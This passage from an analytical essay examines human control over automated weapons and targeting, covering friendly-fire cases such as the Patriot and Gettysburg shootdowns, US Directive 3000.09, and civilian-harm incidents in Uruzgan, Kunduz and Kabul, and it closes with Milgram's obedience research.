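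Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology and not voicing concerns. They mostly blamed the captain, whose decision they called "neither reasonable nor prudent". The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. The investigators accepted that he had lost track of the situation partly for reasons outside his control, and that his team could not help him understand it again.

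The Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident, so the team had had little chance to practise with the carrier. The cruiser's staff took no part in planning that day's strike on Yemen, and Shukla recounts that they had only a few printed slides from the briefing. The slides left out the plan for the fighters defending the group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes, along with a lack of "forceful backup", meaning nobody challenged the captain firmly enough.

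The carrier's watch officer could also have intervened. The group's rules let the cruiser act unless a superior overruled it, so the officer supervised the Gettysburg much as an operator supervises an automatic weapon. After the first launch, someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us". Almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order from the watch officer. According to Shukla, the second missile followed the first by about 40 seconds, so only a very quick order could have prevented its launch. But while no order came, any other aircraft in the area remained at risk.

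The Navy has since spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and started 15 training initiatives, officials told TWZ. They had found that the IFF problem also affected other ships. No published results show whether crews now recognise such faults sooner.

### Comparing the crews

| Aircraft | What the system showed | Time to decide | How the mistake began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | An anti-radiation missile | Under 10 seconds | The system misclassified the jet |
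| F/A-18, 2003 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Very short | Interference created a false track |
| Flight 655, 1988 | An aircraft climbing | Under 4 minutes | The crew misread or misreported accurate data |
| Flight 752, 2020 | An aircraft approaching Tehran | About 45 seconds | The crew misaligned the launcher |
| Super Hornets, 2024 | Unknown tracks | 1 to 3 minutes | IFF failed, and the watch team did not know |

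The Patriot shootdown of the Tornado fits reasonably well the common description of it as a case of too much trust in a machine. Writers, including Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, often present the Vincennes as a case of too little, but that is less exact because its crew did not reject the system as a whole. They believed a supposed F-14 reply that came through the ship's own equipment and lost sight of the altitude, which came through it too. Somebody needed to check the altitude again, because telling the crew to trust the system more would not have settled which reading to believe.

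More time would not necessarily have saved the aircraft either. The crew of the Vincennes had the longest to decide and still fired on an airliner. Extra seconds help only if the crew uses them for a check that can reveal the mistake, such as comparing two altitude readings or calling another radar unit. Other people had much longer to prevent the accidents. The Army had test results showing that Patriot misclassified tracks, and the crew of the Gettysburg had a week of IFF failures in its log.

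Communication failed in nearly every case. The crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado lacked the equipment to see the wider air picture, and the Iranian operator's message never arrived. On the Vincennes, people in the same room passed each other wrong information.

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, studied 28 air-defence systems and argue that automation has left operators with a small but "impossibly complex" role. They set three conditions for meaningful control of a particular engagement: operators must understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses; understand the situation; and be able to scrutinise the machine's output. Neither the Patriot crews nor the Gettysburg's watch team met the first condition. Nobody had taught the Patriot crews their system's weaknesses, and nobody had told the watch team about that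 night's faults, which general training could not have covered.

Accidents are a poor guide to how often supervision fails, since armed forces seldom investigate an engagement that a crew correctly stopped. The third Super Hornet, for example, survived and has received far less attention than the other two. Such accidents still happen. Laird writes in *What Operation Epic Fury Revealed About Air and Missile Defense* that Kuwaiti air-defence operators mistook three American F-15Es for Iranian threats and shot them down during the 2026 campaign against Iran. All six crew members survived.

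### What the US Army changed after 2003

The Air Force, which controlled the Patriot crews' operations, immediately responded by barring them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This prevented further accidents, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request, and the crews were lucky that no more came.

The Army then changed the equipment. *Not by widgets alone* (Hawley, Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a control called Weapon Safe, which replaced the improvised use of standby. With Weapon Safe on, the system cannot fire until an operator explicitly consents to engaging a particular track. This directly addresses the confusion that led to the loss of the F/A-18, when an order to prepare had the effect of an order to fire. It would help less in a case like the Tornado's, where the crew would still have had only a few seconds to decide about a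 wrongly labelled aircraft.

In 2006 the Army also tested a larger coordination centre at battalion headquarters, meant to give those deciding a better view of the airspace than two people in a van could have. The test included new software meant to correct faults from the war. Hawley reported that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews had not reached the required standard in training, so the result shows that the new equipment could not make up for weak training, but not whether the centre or the software would have helped a competent crew.

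Training proved harder to change. Hawley's team and the Army's air-defence school ran a successful trial in which experienced instructors gave crews demanding exercises with feedback instead of fixed drills. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the new teaching method, which the team considered more important. By 2011, the Pentagon's director of operational testing was warning that Patriot required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided.

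In 2017, Hawley judged that the most important improvement was that the Army now accepted Patriot could be wrong. Instructors taught crews to question the system's labels and trained them on situations like those of 2003. But courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became fully proficient. When tests departed from the script, crews still made errors like those of 2003.

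## What the operator is authorised to decide

A crew that has learned to doubt its system's labels still needs the authority to act on that doubt. "Human approval" can mean the power to start an engagement, to stop one that someone else has ordered or a machine has begun, or to question the target. Stopping an engagement protects the target only temporarily, because it stays on the target list and another crew may attack it the next morning. Questioning a target can get it removed from the list, but usually only if someone else agrees to recheck it.

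### Rules that settle most of the decision

Rules of engagement determine what an operator has to judge before firing. Under the US military's standing rules, a unit may respond to a hostile act or to signs that someone is about to commit one, so the operator has to judge behaviour. Once a senior authority declares an enemy force hostile, troops may attack its members on sight, and the operator only has to decide whether a person or aircraft belongs to that force.

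Air-defence commanders also set a weapons control status, which can change whether the operator may engage a track even when nothing on the screen has changed.

| Status | When the crew may fire | What this means for an unidentified aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | At anything it has not identified as friendly | The crew may fire |
| Weapons tight | Only at targets it has identified as hostile | The crew must hold fire |
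| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a formal order | The crew must hold fire unless the aircraft is attacking |

In the earlier example of faulty IFF equipment, 370 tracks gave no reply and 270 of them were friendly. Under weapons free, the crew would have permission to fire at any of the 370 that had not been identified as friendly by other means.

Target lists narrow the choice further. Besides the no-strike list, US staff keep a restricted list of valid targets that forces may attack only under certain conditions, such as with a particular weapon. The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* describes the 230-page manual that staff follow when developing a target. Staff establish what the target is during that process, and they seldom give the crew their reasoning along with the conclusion.

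### Limits on expected civilian deaths

Commanders often fix in advance how many civilians a strike may be expected to kill. In US practice, that number mainly determines who must approve the strike. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, air commanders needed Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians. According to a New York Times report that summer, they proposed more than 50 such strikes and received approval for every one. So referring a strike to a more senior person doesn't guarantee that anyone will refuse it.

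Staff can also treat the number as an allowance. Abraham's sources said that early in the war in Gaza, the Israeli army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant that Lavender marked. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. The army says its commanders weigh the harm case by case.

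Even when expected civilian deaths are below the authorised limit, the law requires the officer to weigh them against the military advantage of the strike. Killing 15 civilians to reach one junior fighter may be excessive even if the order allows 20. An officer who only compares an estimate with the limit has not made that judgement, and the estimate may also be wrong. If 60 people normally live in a building and software estimates that 25% of them are still there, the officer sees 15 expected deaths, assuming the strike would kill everyone inside. If half the residents have actually stayed, 30 would die.

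A limit on expected deaths per strike also does not limit the total. If officers approve 100 strikes with 15 expected deaths each, they accept 1,500 expected deaths, even though no strike exceeds the limit. Only the people who set the limit and the number of targets can decide whether that total is acceptable.

### What remains at the console

In the planned strike on an enemy air force's fuel depot, the commander has already decided that the depot is worth attacking. The crew's orders specify the aim point, the weapon and the time. The crew must still decide whether the place below is the depot and whether the scene matches the briefing.

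A crew sent to strike a depot can hold the weapon back if a bus pulls up. It cannot switch to a convoy of fuel trucks leaving the depot unless its orders or a controller allow this. If the crew suspects that the depot now supplies a hospital, it can report this, but headquarters decides whether the depot stays on the target list. A staff officer reviewing the same target at headquarters can send the file back for more checks but cannot order a strike.

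A crew has more authority to fire in self-defence, but less time to decide. If a Patriot battery is under weapons hold and the system labels an approaching object an aircraft with no sign of hostile intent, the crew must hold fire or ask battalion headquarters. If the system labels it an anti-radiation missile, the object threatens the battery itself, and the crew may fire at once. The label therefore affects who makes the decision as well as what the crew believes it is shooting at. When Patriot mislabelled the British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile in 2003, the crew believed the battery was under attack and had the authority to fire without asking headquarters.

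Whoever switches on automatic mode with the launchers ready has in effect already approved the shot, so the crew can only stop it. To question the system's label for a target, the crew needs time and a second source, such as another unit's radar, and the crew that shot down the Tornado had neither.

After the 2003 accidents, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission. This was unusual because the standing rules treat defending a unit as both a right and a duty of its commander. The order reduced the danger the crews posed to friendly aircraft, but it did not give them a better way to identify those aircraft.

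### The text of Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon first issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central requirement is that designers build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define this phrase. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank that annotated the text, notes that the 2023 revision kept the phrase. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) reports that US diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting.

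The requirements for designers are the most specific. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Its controls must be easy for a trained operator to understand, show the state of the system and make clear how to switch functions on and off. The Gettysburg's watch team lacked this kind of feedback and did not know that their IFF had failed.

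Commanders must use a weapon in keeping with its design, testing and approval, and with its operators' training. They may not modify it or use it in a new way if doing so would go beyond its approval. Operators have the fewest duties. They must act with "appropriate care" and follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement. Their service must certify that it has trained them to exercise judgement, so the Directive gives other people much of the responsibility for an operator's judgement.

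The text does not require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon can approve autonomous weapons, including ones that an operator only supervises. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only what an operator has selected, but the operator can select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and the weapon can then attack its members without separate approval for each shot.

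For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials must give their approval before formal development and again before the weapon enters service. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need. The Directive also exempts four kinds of weapon from it:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend bases with people on them, or crewed ships and vehicles, by attacking equipment in a fast or massed attack
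- supervised weapons that defend drones and other uncrewed craft, again by attacking equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemption for defending bases and ships explains how Patriot and Aegis can have automatic modes. Limiting targets to equipment protects people less than it seems to, because an aircraft is equipment and may have people in it. Exempt weapons must still allow appropriate human judgement.

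The Directive, the main US policy on human judgement in weapons, excludes some systems, including mines, cyber weapons and anything that is not a weapon system. The last exclusion matters most for targeting staff, because the Maven Smart System recommends targets but doesn't fire anything. According to Just Security, it is unclear whether the Directive covers software that plans and advises. On a plain reading, the Directive covers the Patriot operator's console but probably not the software that supplies a headquarters with a thousand targets.

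DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) quotes a Pentagon spokesperson as saying that no weapon had been required to undergo the senior review by March 2019. This may mean that nobody had proposed an offensive autonomous weapon, or that every proposed weapon was exempt. In 2023, Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that it did not prohibit any particular weapon (Breaking Defense). Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised Directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

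Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In 2026, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the Directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The Directive does not require a human operator in the loop, and its definition of an autonomous weapon describes a system that works without one.

### Whether the policy changed in 2026

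On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the Directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the military to adopt AI faster while respecting the chain of command. Its accountability clause makes commanders answerable for censorship, surveillance and privacy, but does not mention strikes.

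Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that weaker safeguards would risk friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Members of Congress have also proposed writing parts of the Directive into law. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the one outsiders can examine.

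Pentagon officials approved a new edition of the joint targeting doctrine in April without disclosing it, according to a June Bloomberg report cited in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* by SoftwareSeni, a software company. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) confirms that the joint doctrine has changed, since the service revised its own targeting publication to match. SoftwareSeni interprets the change as turning commanders into supervisors who can veto strikes that AI initiates. This is probably an overstatement, because such a change would conflict with Admiral Cooper's promise about final decisions, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) cite at the start of *Beyond Targeting*. Until the Pentagon releases the new edition, the public can consult only the 2018 edition to see who has authority to approve each targeting decision.

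### Britain's wording

Britain's Ministry of Defence calls for "appropriate human oversight" in its 2024 rules on AI, Joint Service Publication 936, according to a comparison of allied policies on The Cove, an Australian Army website. The rules apply to AI throughout the armed forces, so they cover targeting software as well as weapons and are broader in scope than the American Directive.

An earlier British policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and rules out weapons that operate without it. The ministry accepts either live supervision or limits that people set beforehand as human involvement, so a British commander could comply without anyone approving each shot. Britain rejects in principle a kind of weapon that the United States only requires to be reviewed, but both governments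 leave the meaning of "appropriate" to be settled case by case.

In *Autonomous military targeting*, Overton (2026) criticises the ministry for not recording civilian harm. Without such records, the ministry will find it hard to tell whether its oversight is working.

### Whether commanders or operators should judge

Operators have so little time that it may make sense to place the judgement with people who act earlier. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* argues that designers, commanders and operators share human control, and that operators may have the least. Commanders can think for days before restricting a weapon to one area, period or category of target. Operators mainly "guide, observe, and terminate", and they are the most exposed to automation bias and fatigue.

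Another reason is that the law requires someone to weigh civilian harm against military advantage, and that person has to know what the advantage is. The commander can tell how much the loss of a fuel depot would hurt the enemy air force and whether ground troops are relying on the strike, but the crew above the depot can't.

Just Security describes a case in which a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered. At 30 km/h, they could have driven 10 km in any direction, so they could be anywhere in an area of more than 300 square kilometres. It is uncertain whether the commander's approval still covers a drone that searches this area for individual tanks.

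The Directive states that a general class of targets, or a particular model of tank, does not count as a specific target group. A drone that attacked any tank of the right model would therefore be acting as an autonomous weapon and would normally need the senior review. The Directive does not specify how far a formation can disperse before it stops being a group.

How long an approval remains sound depends on how quickly the facts behind it can change. A commander can decide on Monday to crater a runway on Tuesday, since the runway will still be there. A decision to strike tanks may be out of date within minutes, and a decision to strike a house may be out of date as soon as a family returns to it. In those cases, someone who can see the target at the time of the attack needs the authority to stop it. That person must also know what the planners assumed. If a crew has not been told that a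 depot was expected to be empty at night, it will not realise that lights in the windows matter.

Neither extra time nor a close view guarantees a correct judgement. The planners of the strike on the school in Minab had weeks. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) describes the opposite situation, a 2009 firefight in Afghanistan in which Ramos led a platoon of US Army Rangers. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine gunners reported movement. He authorised them to fire, but they hit the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos still wants a person to make these decisions in close combat, though he thinks software that flagged contradictions might have helped him.

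### The moral crumple zone

Ramos told his commander at once that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. He had been authorised to fire and had done so. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish writes about people who take the blame without having had that much control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, at the expense of the nearest human operator.

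One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes. Elish argues that years of automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand, and that the autopilot then returned control to them at the worst moment. Hawley makes much the same complaint about Patriot.

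Punishment for well-known mistakes has fallen on the people at the console less consistently than we would expect if Elish's idea held for military engagements.

| Mistake | Who faced a penalty |
|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | Nobody. The captain of the Vincennes later received a medal for his period in command |
| Two US Black Hawk helicopters shot down by US jets over Iraq, 1994 | The Air Force court-martialled one officer from a radar plane, who was acquitted, and later imposed lesser penalties on others |
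| Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999 | The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other employees |
| Hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, 2015 | The US military disciplined 16 people, including a general, but brought no criminal charges |
| Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, 2020 | An Iranian court sentenced the missile system's commander to 13 years in prison and nine others to shorter terms |
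| Drone strike in Kabul, 2021 | Nobody |
| World Central Kitchen aid convoy in Gaza, 2024 | The IDF dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders |
| US Navy Super Hornets, 2024 | The Navy removed the captain of the Gettysburg from command |

The Iranian case fits Elish's description best. The man in charge of the misaligned launcher received the longest sentence, while relatives of the dead protested that the court had spared the senior officials responsible. The man did bear some blame, because procedure required him not to fire without permission.

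In most of the other cases, armed forces punished nobody or punished officers who had planned or approved the attack. The bomber crew that hit the Chinese embassy faced no penalty. The captain of the Gettysburg is a borderline case. He had full authority to decide, but the investigators who blamed him also accepted that some causes were outside his control.

These are eight prominent cases, not a representative sample, and several had little to do with automation. Armed forces may also discipline people privately. On the public record, Elish's claim that the lowest-ranking person takes the punishment is usually wrong. Elish's other claim, that blaming people protects the technology, has more support. No manufacturer or designer was publicly penalised in these cases, even though equipment contributed to several of the mistakes.

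The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully lies with "the human operator and the chain of command". This is correct in placing responsibility on people, since no court can try software, but it leaves out those who designed the tool, tested it and declared it ready for use. The Directive assigns them most of the work of making an operator's judgement possible.

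## How command pressure shapes judgement

An operator with the authority to question the choice of a target might not use it, because the organisation has already influenced what the operator believes. Deadlines, quotas and colleagues' expectations can change how people interpret evidence, so commanders seldom have to order anyone to ignore it.

Commanders' demands for numbers can change whom their units count as an enemy. In Vietnam, senior officers of the US Army's 9th Infantry Division pressed their units for high counts of enemy dead. During Operation Speedy Express, from December 1968 to May 1969, the division reported killing 10,899 enemy fighters but captured only 748 weapons, about one for every 15 dead. Units almost certainly counted many civilians as fighters, although retreating fighters may have taken some weapons with them. An Israeli intelligence source told +972 Magazine in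 November 2023 that superiors judged targeting staff by how many targets they produced. Pressure to act quickly can also distort judgement, as when US commanders reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab.

Once a superior has called a vehicle hostile, a subordinate who sees children in it has to contradict the superior to report them. Fear for nearby troops adds to the pressure, and that fear is often justified because a delay may get them killed. A crew can also come to assume that one member's guess is correct, as happened on the Vincennes after people heard that the airliner was an F-14.

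Spreading responsibility over many people can also make each person check less carefully. Suppose four reviewers each have an independent 50% chance of catching an error. Together they will miss about 6% of errors. If each relies on the others and catches only 10%, together they will miss about 66%, which is more than the 50% one careful reviewer would miss alone.

### Uruzgan, 2010

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters destroyed three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan. The US military counted 15 or 16 dead, while elders from the victims' villages counted 23.

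A US special forces team landed near the village of Khod, and intercepted calls suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack it. A few hours after the landing, the crew of a gunship protecting the team noticed vehicles a few miles away and saw two drivers flash their headlights. The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*, condensed from a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that within six minutes the team radioed that its commander's intent was "to destroy the vehicles and the personnel". Everyone who watched the vehicles after that knew that he hoped to destroy them but still needed positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that the target was a legitimate military one.

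The gunship soon had to leave. Its commander later told investigators that the crew had known the soldiers would be less safe without it, according to testimony quoted in Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*. A Predator drone crew in Nevada took over the watch. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video.

The screeners raised the most important doubt at 5:37 a.m., when they reported one or more children near the vehicles. The drone's camera operator swore, said he did not think children would be out at that hour and demanded a still image. The pilot asked why the screeners were "so quick to call kids but not to call a rifle". He then told the ground team about "a possible rifle and two possible children". About two hours later, the team asked whether the children were teenagers or toddlers, and the camera operator said they looked more like adolescents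 or teenagers. The team's radio operator replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

That reply treated the children only as possible fighters. Nobody seems to have used their presence as evidence about the whole group, even though families are more likely than an attacking force to travel with children.

The crew applied a lower standard to weapons. In *Compliance Trap*, an Article 36 study of the investigation's transcripts, Holder (2022) writes that the crew identified three rifles and the screeners agreed. But according to The Week, nobody had clearly identified any weapons. Searches after the strike found none.

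The crew also interpreted the travellers' other behaviour as signs of an attack. When the men stopped to pray, one crew member said, "This is definitely it, this is their force". The crew reported a scuffle beside a vehicle as a possible use of human shields. When the vehicles turned away from Khod, the crew thought they were trying to outflank the soldiers. By the time of the strike, the vehicles were about 12 miles from the soldiers and had been driving west for almost three hours.

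The screeners could not speak to the commander directly. According to *Kill Chain*, a book excerpt in HuffPost, one analyst watched the video while another typed up what it showed. A screener sent this by text chat to an intelligence coordinator in Nevada, who sat with the pilot. The pilot radioed the ground team, whose radio operator informed the commander. Five people stood between the analyst and the person making the decision. If each passed on a doubt without weakening it four times out of five, about a third of doubts would reach the commander intact.

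The military's inquiry, summarised in U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), found that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. It credited the ground commander with patience for waiting several hours, but criticised the command posts above him for failing to analyse the situation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), the crew's reports led him to believe that the vehicles held only armed insurgents. His stated intent had probably influenced those reports, so he may have mistaken them for independent confirmation of his first suspicion.

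Holder argues that the rules themselves contributed. The crew worked hard to meet the conditions for a lawful strike, such as finding weapons, and gave little thought to whether they had misunderstood the whole scene. Holder accepts that one incident cannot show how common this is. Without such rules, though, the team might have attacked at 5:14, when it first announced its intent. The rules gave the crew more than three extra hours, but they spent most of that time looking for reasons to attack.

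### The Kunduz hospital, 2015

On 3 October 2015, a US AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by Doctors Without Borders in the Afghan city of Kunduz. The crew had watched the hospital for 68 minutes before firing 211 rounds over half an hour. The military reported 30 deaths, while Doctors Without Borders (2016) reported 42, including 14 of its staff.

U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) includes long extracts from the gunship crew's conversations. The crew had taken off 69 minutes early to help American troops under attack, so they had no briefing and no charts of protected sites. Because of a communications failure, they then didn't receive the email with the hospital's location.

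Afghan special forces planned to raid a compound belonging to the Afghan intelligence service, which the Americans believed the Taliban held. The American ground commander gave the gunship its coordinates through an air controller, a soldier who directs aircraft. The gunship had moved away from the city to avoid a threat from the ground, and its sensors were less accurate at that distance. The coordinates seemed to point to an empty field, and the crew mistook the hospital, a large compound about 300 metres away, for the target.

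The operator of the gunship's television camera came closest to finding the mistake. When the aircraft returned to a position over the city, he entered the coordinates again, and the camera pointed to a different compound, which was the correct one. He told the crew he wanted to be "100% sure that this is the correct compound" before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator answered "Copy", and the pilot did not respond. The navigator asked the controller for a better description, but said that the coordinates led to an open field and never mentioned that they now matched another building.

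The crew asked people on the ground at least seven questions before firing. The answers did not reveal the error, partly because each side left out relevant information.

| What the crew asked | The answer from the ground | What one side did not tell the other |
|---|---|---|
| Is the large compound the target? | Yes, about 15 seconds later | The crew did not give the compound's coordinates |
| What does the target look like? | A walled compound with several buildings and an arched gate on the north side | The crew did not say that the coordinates matched a second compound |
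| What does "soften the target" mean? | Destroy anything that might impede the Afghan force | The crew did not say that it had seen no hostile behaviour |
| Is the target the T-shaped building? | Yes, clear to engage | The controller did not say that he and the commander could not see it |

The description of the compound would have fitted much of the city, so a match was weak evidence that the crew had found the right one. The hospital's north gate had a covered overhang that could pass for an arch, and the crew decided together that it matched. Their earlier doubt was well founded, but one crew member later wrote that after this they knew "with 100% certainty" that they had the right compound.

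The camera operator also complained that the controller was "being very vague" about whom to attack. The officer in charge of the guns was puzzled too, but began one remark to the navigator with "I don't want to tell you how to do your job". The crew discussed these worries among themselves but raised them as polite requests for clarification. A blunter message, such as "your coordinates fall on a different building and nobody here is acting like a fighter", would have given the ground commander something to check.

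The ground commander had reasons to hurry. His soldiers had been fighting for almost four days with little rest. He heard gunfire and believed that the Taliban had pinned down the Afghan convoy near its target, and an Afghan partner was urging him to "strike now". The convoy was actually about 9 km from the target, and nobody was shooting at it. *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016) reports that the military also cited fatigue and a high pace of operations. The investigators still concluded that both the ground commander and the aircraft's commander had failed to distinguish civilians from fighters. The clearance from the ground did not excuse the aircraft's commander, because he had a duty to ask for clarification when the instructions suggested an unauthorised use of force.

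Responsibility was spread just as widely above the crew. At least 35 people had received the hospital's coordinates by email before the attack. A minute before firing, the crew radioed the target's coordinates to an air headquarters that knew where the hospital was, but nobody there acknowledged the message. Hospital staff began calling American officials at 2:19 a.m., 11 minutes into the attack. A special operations headquarters then asked the crew whether its fire was affecting a facility to the south, but did not order it to stop. The warnings passed through several levels of command, and the firing ended at about 2:38, according to CENTCOM's summary of the investigation.

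### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla in Kabul, killing three men and seven children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation.

Three days before the strike, a bomber had killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at the airport. Intelligence pointed to another attack, possibly involving a white Corolla. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan* reports that a strike cell in Qatar followed the car for eight hours and made a series of assumptions about what it saw. Analysts decided that a package loaded into the car contained explosives, according to documents obtained by The New York Times and described in Truthout's *Report Reveals US Lied About Afghan Civilians Killed in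 2021 Drone Strike*. They also took the driver's irregular route as a sign that he was trying to avoid surveillance.

Eight hours of watching should have given the cell a chance to correct its first suspicion, but it could also have strengthened that suspicion without adding any evidence. In an invented example, analysts start with a 10% belief that a car carries a bomb. They then see five events, such as a stop at an office or a man loading a container, that are equally likely whether the driver is an aid worker or a bomber. Their belief should stay at 10%, but if they wrongly treat each event as twice as likely for a bomber, it will rise to 78%.

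Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, interviewed 29 people, including 22 who had taken part directly. His report is classified, but the public summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), attributes the civilian casualties to mistakes in execution, breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief. It found no violation of the law of war. Said told reporters he had found an "aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved", as quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

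The public summary does not identify anyone who questioned the target before the launch. CBS News reported that video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed at the time. The best-known warning came from the CIA, outside the cell. CNN reported in September 2021 that the agency had urgently warned of civilians in the area, possibly including children, but only seconds before the missile hit. So the people making the decision may have had no doubts to suppress. Said recommended adding people to challenge a strike team's conclusions, according to Military Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike* (2021).

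Military analysts reported within minutes of the missile landing that it might have killed civilians, and within three hours they believed that at least three children were dead. Officials were still telling the public that they had "no indications" of civilian deaths. These details come from a separate inquiry that the military never finished. The New York Times had to sue for 66 redacted pages of it, according to JURIST's *New York Times releases redacted US military report* (2023).

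In the summary, Said asks readers to remember the danger to the troops at the airport and the advantage of hindsight. The danger was real, and if the car had carried a bomb, waiting could have killed many people. The cell therefore had reason to act on less certainty than usual, but the danger did not make ordinary errands evidence of an attack.

### A platoon leader's account

Commanders can make this kind of mistake without pressure from above. In October 2026, Ramos described the moments before he authorised his Rangers to fire at the wrong position in 2009. They were 20 hours into a 27-hour battle in the mountains of eastern Afghanistan, had taken casualties and had climbed from 7,000 to 10,000 feet. He could hear unease in his squad leaders' voices. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction", he wrote, and he trusted his men.

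Ramos does not mention a superior urging him to fire or a subordinate objecting. But soldiers who expect an approaching enemy may take any movement for the enemy, so the reports that reached him may have been less independent than they sounded. He was recalling the events 17 years later, and we cannot tell from his account whether this happened. The account does show why asking a commander to wait until his sources agree may not be enough.

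### Experiments on obedience

The best-known research on pressure from authority is Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963). Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told 40 men that they were helping to study the effects of punishment on learning. An experimenter instructed each man to give another person a stronger electric shock after every wrong answer, up to 450 volts. The other person was an actor and received no shocks. At 300 volts he pounded on the wall, and he soon stopped answering. Twenty-six of the 40 men (65%) continued to 450 volts.

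Milgram's later variations resemble a crew's situation more closely. When the experimenter gave instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of participants went to 450 volts. When two other apparent volunteers refused to go on, only 4 of 40 participants continued to the end. But when the work was divided, so that someone else pressed the switch and the participant only helped with the procedure, 37 of 40 continued to the end.

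Critics have long doubted that participants in Milgram's experiments believed the shocks were real. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry et al., 2020) examined an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 variations of the experiment, people who fully believed that the learner was in pain gave weaker shocks than people who had doubts. This suggests that the 65% obedience rate overstates how many people would knowingly hurt someone. But participants reported their beliefs afterwards, so some who had obeyed may have claimed disbelief as an excuse.

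Other critics question whether the experiment measured obedience. The psychologist Jerry Burger partly replicated it in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons. The experimenter's last prompt to reluctant participants was an order, "You have no other choice, you must go on", and nobody who heard it continued. Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher argue that Milgram's participants carried on because they identified with the scientific purpose. This fits the drone crew in Uruzgan better than blind obedience does, since the crew wanted to protect the soldiers on the ground and nobody ordered them to dispute the reports of children.

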